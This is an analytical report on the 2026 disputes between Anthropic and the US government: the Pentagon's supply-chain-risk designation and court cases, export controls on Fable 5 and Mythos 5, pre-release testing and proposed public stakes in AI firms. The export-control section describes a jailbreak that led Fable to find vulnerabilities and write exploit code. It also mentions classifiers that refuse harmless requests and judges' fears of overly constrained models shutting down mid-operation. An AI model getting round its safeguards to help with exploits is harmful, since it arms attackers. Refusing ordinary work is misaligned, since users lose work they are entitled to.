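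Unpredictability is also a weak reason for excluding only Anthropic. All large language models are hard to inspect and sometimes refuse or misunderstand requests, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any comparable model. That left trust as the only difference between Anthropic and other suppliers, including OpenAI.

Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had stopped trusting it because it had criticised the Pentagon in public. For two years, officials had worked under the same limits, praised Claude's performance and raised no supply-chain concern. Hegseth made his threat only after newspapers had reported the dispute, and the government acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. In the official memo, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

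Anthropic also objected that it had received no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer them. An answer could have changed the decision, because Michael's main accusation rested on a mistake about how the software works. Finally, the company denied any hostile intent and pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for six months. A buyer that suspected sabotage would surely have disconnected it sooner. The time needed to replace software in classified systems might explain the delay, but it hardly explains why Michael was still trying to sign a new contract.

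The government replied that it would have treated Anthropic the same way if the company had refused the clause and said nothing in public. Whether that was true was the central factual dispute in both courts, because the government may choose suppliers based on the terms they offer but may not punish a company for its opinions.

### Anthropic's victory in San Francisco

Anthropic filed both challenges on 9 March, five days after the notice. In San Francisco, it contested Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252. On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended all three. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic or prevent the department from lawfully switching suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, so the injunction remained in force.

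Lin decided the case without a trial on 27 August and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company's speech, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it a hearing. She also held that Congress aimed section 3252 at covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on its terms.

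The government's paperwork made its defence harder. Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, Michael's memo was dated Monday, and Hegseth signed on Tuesday. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth declared that no milder measure would do, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that anyone had considered one. Lin inferred that officials had written the justification to fit a decision they had already made.

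Later events also weakened the government's claim that it feared Anthropic. In April, the company introduced Mythos, a model it offered first for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. According to news reports in the court file, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos around then.

One step in Lin's reasoning is less convincing. The government had argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been designated even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so its refusal could not be the real reason. But a customer may reasonably trust a supplier that agrees to its terms more than one that refuses them. The timing and the officials' own words are better evidence of retaliation.

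Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and its claims against several agencies that had taken no final action. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

### The Pentagon's victory in Washington

The case over the designation under the 2018 act, No. 26-1049, went to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit). More than a dozen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including former judges, retired officials and technology trade associations. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported it in a personal capacity, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the government.

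On 8 April, three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's supply of AI during an active military conflict. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes this passage and records that the court agreed to hear the case quickly. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that from then on Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies.

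Two of the three judges expressed doubts about Anthropic's case at the hearing in May. Gregory Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, strongly criticised Hegseth's decision.

The court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a risk covered by the act, whether the department or its contractors used it (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). He gave great weight to the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds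 Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In his view, balancing the risks of a new technology was the defence secretary's job, and the courts should respect the result. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Henderson dissented because she read the act's definition of a supply-chain risk more narrowly.

The two courts applied different statutes, so they could reach different conclusions about the designations without contradicting each other, but their findings on retaliation conflicted. Lin and Katsas examined the same meeting, posts and memo. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its opinions, while Katsas accepted that they had acted on a security concern.

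The majority's concern about failed operations deserves to be taken seriously, and Hegseth knows more than a judge about what a commander can tolerate. But that concern is weak support for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In the 2018 act, Congress wrote about people who sabotage or manipulate a product. Anthropic had announced its limits in a contract, and the Pentagon could read them and buy something else. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress had explained which kinds of threat it meant.

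On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, meaning before all its active judges. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where nothing suggests hostility or a bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

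The court had not announced a decision by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the open conflict with Lin's ruling gives the judges another reason to take this case.

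### What the exclusion cost

The Pentagon contract was small for Anthropic. Its full value, $200 million over two years, is little more than one day of the company's revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The danger was losing business from the many companies that use Claude to make what they sell to the government.

Many of these companies reacted before any court had ruled. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the designation meant for them. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude.

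Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose between 50 and 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. It made this estimate to persuade a judge that it was suffering serious harm, so it had a strong incentive to estimate high. Lin's injunction removed the broadest measures within four weeks. By September, according to Reuters, Anthropic was saying the designation had cost it billions in lost business.

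Any such loss does not show in the company's total sales. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and April 2026, just after the ban. Even a loss of $5 billion would be less than a month's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May. In November, less than eight weeks after the defeat in Washington, investors paid more than the expected price for its shares.

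These figures show that commercial demand was far larger than anything the Pentagon took away, though Anthropic might have grown faster without the ban. The shortage of computing power probably reduced the harm, because Anthropic could use the capacity freed by departing contractors to serve other customers. The same departures would have hurt much more in a year with idle data centres.

The dispute could also have attracted some customers who admired Anthropic's stand or disliked the government's methods. Revenue growth is poor evidence of this, since programmers and office workers were already buying Claude Code and Cowork in large numbers.

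The September ruling may still drive away customers whom the designation does not legally bind. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor with both military and civilian customers that keeps using Claude would have to keep it out of one part of its business and prove it. Using a single competing model everywhere may be cheaper and safer, even if Claude is better, so OpenAI and Google can win business without lowering their prices.

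The exclusion leaves Anthropic exposed to further decisions by the government, which also put export controls on the company's strongest models in June 2026. But federal agencies kept returning to Anthropic when it had something they wanted. The talks about Mythos began six weeks after Trump wrote that the government would never do business with the company again.

### What a smaller company could have afforded

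A less wealthy developer would have had the same legal rights but much less time to use them. Suppose a company earns $500 million a year, $200 million of it from the Pentagon and defence contractors. If it loses between half and all of that business, as Anthropic feared for itself, its revenue falls by 20 to 40 per cent. With serving costs of 40 cents per dollar of revenue, it has $60 million to $120 million less each year for research and training. Its research and training costs stay the same, so it has to raise money from investors who know the government considers it a security risk.

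The courts worked quickly by their own standards, but 27 days still passed between Trump and Hegseth announcing the broadest orders and Lin suspending them. A company with a few large customers could lose most of them in that time, and winning later would not oblige any of them to return. In Washington, Anthropic waited more than six months for a ruling and then lost. Meanwhile, it was paying lawyers to argue two cases, one of which required a main brief, a reply, several supplementary briefs and four volumes of documents. Civil liberties groups can file briefs supporting a small company, but the company would still have to pay its staff during the litigation.

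A smaller developer would also have been vulnerable through its suppliers. When Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all invested in the company or promised to, so they had strong reasons to wait for a judge to rule before taking drastic action. A cloud company has no such reason to take a risk for a small customer, particularly when it can quickly rent the same machines to someone else. The smaller developer could have lost its data centres because of an order that the government's lawyers later declined to defend.

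A smaller company would therefore probably have accepted the "any lawful use" clause or quietly given up the contract, whatever it thought about private firms limiting how a state uses their products. It might also have faced less pressure. The Pentagon valued Claude highly and had been using it in classified work, so Anthropic's two limits affected systems that officers already relied on. Hegseth could have ignored the same limits in a model his department did not need.

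## US export controls on Anthropic's strongest models

In June 2026 a Commerce Department order took Anthropic's two strongest models off the market for 18 days, in the United States as well as abroad. The department went much further than the Pentagon, which could only refuse to buy from Anthropic and make its contractors do the same. Anthropic was able to offer the models again after it added a safeguard and promised the government earlier access to future models. OpenAI had a similar model almost ready and agreed to limit its release when officials asked.

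### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let attackers in. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic protected Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block risky requests, and deliberately made them cautious enough to refuse many harmless requests.

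At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg story republished by News Times (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

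Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which relays Reuters. He did not explain what had prompted this fear. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials told the company verbally that they believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards.

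Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, quotes analysts who suspected that Amazon, which also sells competing models, did not mind seeing the leading developer stumble. But Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, so real alarm is the more likely motive. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would not tell Congress whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

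### How export law can reach a model on a server

Export law covers technology as well as goods. Under the "deemed exports" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States, counts as exporting it to that person's country.

Someone who uses a model over the internet does not receive technology in the usual sense, because the model's parameters stay in the data centre. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had treated remote access to cloud software as not an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick departed from this by treating access to a model as a "release" of controlled technology, which the law firm calls novel. It also points to a bill in Congress that would give BIS power over remote access, which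 suggests that BIS did not already have it.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because it might reach military intelligence in certain countries.

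BIS has often used private notices of this kind, called "is-informed" letters, to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It had never used one to cover every foreigner in every country. The stated risk concerned a few hostile governments, but the order also shut out Canadian programmers and British banks.

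An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his legal authority. The department lifted the controls soon afterwards, so the courts may never rule on that claim in this case.

The order stopped domestic sales because an AI company knows so little about its users. An exporter of machines can check the delivery address, but Anthropic may have only an email address and a payment card, neither of which shows citizenship. An American corporate customer may also employ people from dozens of countries, and letting even one foreign employee use Fable would have broken the order. Anthropic could perhaps have checked passports and reopened the service to Americans, but that would have taken time, and its business customers would have had to sort their staff by nationality.

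### The terms for restoring access

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff, and to let its own foreign employees use it. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed under export controls, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. Returning Mythos 5 first makes sense if the department was mainly worried about unknown users.

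Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on social media that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

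For future models, Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to the models and safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. After the controls ended, it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5.

### The security case and the objections

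The government had good reason to worry about the underlying model. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities through Fable. Anthropic also expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. If a foreign intelligence service found one first, it would be very unlikely to report it.

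The jailbreak that Amazon found was a much weaker reason for the order. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but dozens of security executives signed a letter that similarly said any model built to write secure code has this ability. If so, cutting off Chinese military intelligence from Fable took away only what it could still get from Kimi.

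Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode who signed the letter, told Roytburg that defenders as well as attackers had lost a useful tool. He said the usual remedy for a jailbreak is to tell the developer and let it repair the model. According to Axios, the administration counters that Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Outsiders cannot tell which account is fairer without a record of those conversations.

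The process is easier to judge. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in a letter whether the department had tested competing models against the same standard and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). The questions were reasonable, since GPT-5.5 remained on sale throughout. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds for all developers, so that companies know in advance which models are likely to cause concern.

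Kessler said that assessing such risks was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency order to withdraw the model.

The order may also have helped foreign competitors. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that customers abroad might turn to products from their own countries, though he thought only China had a serious alternative. A bank in Singapore that lost Fable overnight has good reason to keep a second supplier, and the US government cannot switch off a Chinese model that the bank runs on its own machines.

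### Why OpenAI and Google fared differently

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed but objected to making this the normal procedure, arguing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such limits keep the best tools from the people who need them. After CAISI tested the model, OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July. A White House official denied approving the release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

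| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| First release | 9 June | 26 June, selected partners only | 21 July |
| Government action | Compulsory licence three days after release | Request to limit the release beforehand | No reported restriction |
| General availability | Fable restored on 1 July | 9 July | 21 July |

The best explanation for Google's easier summer is that it had not released a comparably capable model. Its stronger Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, and the main improvement in 3.6 Flash was that it cost less to run than its predecessor (Sankrityayan, 2026, *Gemini 3.6 Flash Is Here*). Capability also explains officials' interest in OpenAI. A source told Axios that they intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. In OpenAI's own tests, the best version of GPT-5.6 roughly matched Mythos Preview, Anthropic's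 earlier model, on one measure of finding and exploiting flaws.

Timing, rather than capability, helps explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request. Fable was already in public use when the government learned of the jailbreak, so officials had to recall it or leave it running. GPT-5.6 was still unreleased, and OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that did not satisfy the Commerce Department. The evidence for timing is strong because the dates are public. Still, officials could have asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily before ordering it to.

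It is harder to establish that the two companies differed in how they consulted the government. OpenAI had been working with the administration on its release since before the order against Anthropic, but Anthropic had also consulted the government, which joined British officials and private testers in trying to break Fable's safeguards before release. Evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were stronger is also weak. Amazon's report gave officials a specific complaint about Fable, but nobody has published a comparison showing that GPT-5.6 was harder to jailbreak.

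Political hostility could explain why the order was so harsh. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk three months earlier. Two days after Lutnick's letter, Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out "forever". His department then announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic's models.

This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Hegseth did not write the export order, and Lutnick lifted it within three weeks, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court. An administration that mainly wanted to punish Anthropic would have had little reason to settle so fast, or to hold back OpenAI's model in the meantime. Capability and timing probably explain most of the difference, and bad relations probably made officials less willing to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt.

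### Customers and the share sale

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Those users could still use its older models, so most of them had a worse service rather than none. Companies that had rebuilt their work around Fable had more to undo. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality, which would be a new expense even for companies that had never exported anything.

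The order came while Anthropic was preparing its share sale, and showed investors that the government could remove the company's best product in an evening. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, barely changed its central estimate of mid-December 2026 for the sale, but it lowered the chance of a sale before late May 2027 from about 88 to 78 per cent because it expected regulators to examine the new risk closely.

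The sale went ahead in November, slightly earlier than the central forecast. Anthropic had warned investors that government actions could reduce revenue, disrupt the business and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The order evidently did not deter enough buyers to delay the sale, though it might have if the models had still been offline in the autumn.

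### Government testing before release

The government had tested models before the dispute. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of versions with reduced or no safeguards, to see what the underlying model could do. That month it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements.

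Trump had ordered a more formal system on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Officials must develop a secret test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence for releasing a model.

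Officials presented the resulting framework to leading AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to it, and pieced together its main terms from sources and press reports. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees may have only limited access.

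How voluntary this is depends on what happens to a company that declines. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the new procedure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the system a "de facto licensing regime". That seems a fair description for the strongest models, because after June a developer would be taking a large risk if it released one without showing it to the government first.

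A review is largely a fixed cost, so it is a bigger burden for a developer with few sales. Computing power for safety tests accounts for the smaller part of that cost. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is about $1.4 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

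Waiting for a government review costs a start-up much more than staffing it. A start-up that spends $50 million a month and has only one product, a new model, would need another $50 million from investors to get through a 30-day review. It could do little useful work on the model in the meantime, because the model must be nearly finished before the review begins. Assigning 20 specialists to the review for that month, at $500,000 a year each, would add only about $830,000. A large developer also loses sales of the new model, but it can rely on revenue from its older ones, as Anthropic did in June. It may also already employ people with security clearances who know the officials involved.

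Most small developers will not face these burdens, because their models are not strong enough to be covered. Open-weight models also appear to fall outside the framework, which could help companies that are trying to catch up. But some of those companies told Nolan they feared customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. These companies were absent when officials presented the rules, and start-ups are not allowed to see the threshold, which makes it hard to plan for.

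## Proposals for the US government to own part of AI companies

In the summer of 2026, while the government was restricting Anthropic's models, politicians and AI executives were discussing whether it should own part of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of every large developer. OpenAI reportedly suggested 5 per cent, and President Trump liked the idea but didn't settle on a number. A shareholding would give the public a claim on the industry's gains, but it would also make the government part-owner of companies that it buys from, regulates and can take to court. By early December, no AI developer had announced a transfer of shares to the government, which had already made similar deals in other industries.

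### Intel, Nvidia and US Steel

In August 2025, the US government acquired 9.9 per cent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. About $5.7 billion came from grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion from other awards, according to Particle.news' *Trump Says He Should Have Sought a Bigger U.S. Stake in Intel*. The government also received a five-year warrant to buy roughly another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share. Trump later summed up his offer as "we'll help you, but you have to give us 10 percent", according to a transcript that Senate Democrats published.

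By May 2026, the government's Intel shares were worth more than $50 billion, Quartz reported. Trump calls the whole amount profit, ignoring the $8.9 billion the government paid for them. The gain was also partly luck, because chip shares in general had risen steeply. Trump still cites the Intel deal when asked about AI companies.

In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the US government a share of its sales rather than a stake in the company. It would pay 15 per cent of its revenue from Chinese sales of the H20, one of its weaker AI chips, in return for export licences. That December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the stronger H200 if the government received 25 per cent.

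US Steel gave the US government a golden share to win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets the government veto plant closures and certain other decisions, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026).

### From Sanders's bill to Trump's "I might"

Altman first suggested a government shareholding to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. In April 2026, OpenAI published a policy paper recommending a public wealth fund to invest on behalf of all citizens. The paper left politicians and AI companies to work out where the fund's initial money would come from.

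Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed a much larger transfer in early June and introduced a bill on 18 June. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, sets out the main terms. A one-time tax would put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. A seven-member commission would vote with these shares and could block decisions it thought would hurt the public. The president would choose the members from a list that Congress supplied, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies such as Google would have to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses.

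Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that paying out 5 per cent a year would give everyone in the country more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since $350 billion split among about 340 million people is roughly $1,030 each. But OpenAI and Anthropic were still making operating losses in the third quarter, so the fund would probably have to sell shares every year to raise that much cash. The office also says the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would lose none of its own money, but the public's fund would bear half of any fall.

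Trump took up the idea on 5 June. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). His remarks surprised some of the companies. Semafor reported that his cabinet had discussed two ways to hold the shares. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta and several Republican senators were unenthusiastic about the idea. Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it.

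On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested that it and other leading developers each give the government 5 per cent of their shares. The shares would go into a fund loosely modelled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cites a person familiar with the conversations, who said they were very preliminary.

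Later that day, news sites reported that Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a government stake in the company. The denial came from one unnamed source, who spoke to Freifeld and Alper of Reuters. Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond. The denial is probably accurate, because a source had told NOTUS much the same in June, but neither side made it on the record. Anthropic had proposed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens, but this did not commit it to handing over its own shares.

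In an interview with TIME published on 1 October, Trump was still undecided about the government taking stakes in AI companies. He said he would not nationalise the leading developers. When asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two months later, no agreement had followed.

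Axios noted that any agreement would probably need an act of Congress. The CHIPS Act gave the government money to offer Intel, but no equivalent programme exists for AI developers.

| Arrangement | What the government gets | What the company gets | Government's say in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | 9.9% of the shares and a warrant for about 5% more | $8.9bn in grants and awards | Passive holding |
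| Nvidia, 2025 | 15%, later 25%, of revenue from certain chips sold to China | Permission to export them | None |
| US Steel, 2025 | One golden share | Approval for a merger | Veto over plant closures and some other decisions |
| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | 50% of each large AI company | No payment | Votes through a commission of seven |
| OpenAI's reported idea, July 2026 | 5% of each leading developer | No payment | Not specified |

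### What a grant of 5 per cent would cost

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has 1,000 million shares, each worth $1,000. It issues new shares and gives them to a public fund until the fund owns 5 per cent of the company:

New shares ÷ (1,000 million + new shares) = 5%, so new shares = 52.6 million

The company has received no cash, so it is still worth $1 trillion, but it now has 1,052.6 million shares:

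Price per share = $1 trillion ÷ 1,052.6 million = $950

The fund's shares are worth $50 billion. The existing owners have as many shares as before, but each share is worth $50 less, so together they have lost $50 billion. Economists call this dilution. A shareholder with a quarter of the company, which is roughly Microsoft's position in OpenAI, would lose $12.5 billion, nearly as much as the $13 billion Microsoft committed to OpenAI. Employees' shares would also lose 5 per cent of their value.

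The company would also give up the $52.6 billion it could raise by selling the 52.6 million shares to investors at $1,000 each. That would be enough to cover OpenAI's adjusted operating losses for more than a year at the third-quarter rate.

Deutscher calculated in July that a gift of a 5 per cent stake would be worth $42.6 billion from OpenAI and $48.25 billion from Anthropic. At Anthropic's share price on 1 December, its 5 per cent would be worth about $100 billion, nearly as much as the company raised by going public.

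### What the public would gain

The government could instead tax AI companies. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance, responded to OpenAI's idea with "JUST. TAX. THEM." But a tax on profits collects nothing from a company that is losing money, and its investors can become very rich years before it makes a profit. A public fund that owned shares would gain when the investors did.

Turning that gain into payments would be harder. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he expects no normal dividends from AI companies for a very long time. The fund could sell shares instead, but 5 per cent stakes would raise little per person in a country of 340 million. Stakes of that size in OpenAI, at its March valuation, and in Anthropic, at its December share price, would together be worth about $143 billion. Paying out a twentieth of that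 each year would give each person about $21. Stakes in Google and Meta would add to this, but the total would remain far below Sanders's $1,000.

Supporters also hope that public ownership would make people more willing to accept AI. In a Quinnipiac poll that NOTUS cites, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Sanders argues that the companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should have a say in what they do next. His bill would give the public that say because the commission could vote. A passive 5 per cent stake would give people a little money and no influence, which seems unlikely to reassure someone who fears losing a job.

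Investors told Axios that OpenAI's suggestion looked like a public relations stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* called it a hedge against a much larger transfer, such as the one Sanders wants. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, dismissed it as "tip money" and also demanded half. These suspicions are reasonable, but OpenAI's motive wouldn't change the value of the shares, and what the company expects in return is a bigger concern.

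### A government that is both owner and regulator

Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, warned in NOTUS that a government with shares in AI companies might avoid enforcing safety rules that would lower the shares' value. The sums involved make this risk seem less serious. If the government owned 5 per cent of a $1 trillion developer, and the share price fell by a tenth after the government delayed the developer's new model, the government would lose $5 billion, less than 0.1 per cent of its annual spending.

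But particular politicians would make the decision, and Trump has presented Intel's share price as a personal achievement. Bessent's plan would increase the pressure on them, because if millions of families held the shares in their children's accounts, they would see the price fall and know which official had caused it.

Nvidia's case shows that the government's financial interest in a company does not always stop it from investigating that company. The government takes a share of Nvidia's revenue from sales in China, yet the Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its deal with Groq to avoid a merger review. However, both the payments and the likely fine are small for Nvidia, and a case that threatened half the value of a public fund would be a much harder test.

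A stake in only one developer would distort competition the most. If the government had owned 5 per cent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic at the start of 2026, it would have had a financial interest in excluding Anthropic from Pentagon work and in taking its best models off the market in June. Even if officials had honest security reasons for both decisions, Anthropic's customers and the courts would have had good cause to doubt them.

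NOTUS points out that public ownership could make a federal bailout more likely. A lender that expected the government to rescue OpenAI would charge it less interest than it would charge a rival with the same finances. For companies that have promised hundreds of billions of dollars to suppliers, cheaper borrowing could be worth more than the shares they gave the government.

Even if the government takes stakes in AI companies with good intentions, politicians could later use them for political ends. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has cautioned against government stakes partly because of what Democrats might do with them. Democrats could raise the same objection about Trump. Sanders's bill would create a commission that could stop dangerous projects, but it could also stop a harmless one that the president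 disliked. Non-voting shares, like those Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic, would remove most of this risk, but they would give the public no say in how the companies are run.

### Whether 5 per cent is the same for everyone

OpenAI wanted other developers to give shares too. This makes sense for its investors, who would otherwise lose 5 per cent while Anthropic's and Google's lost nothing. Owning shares in several large developers would also give the government less reason to favour one over another.

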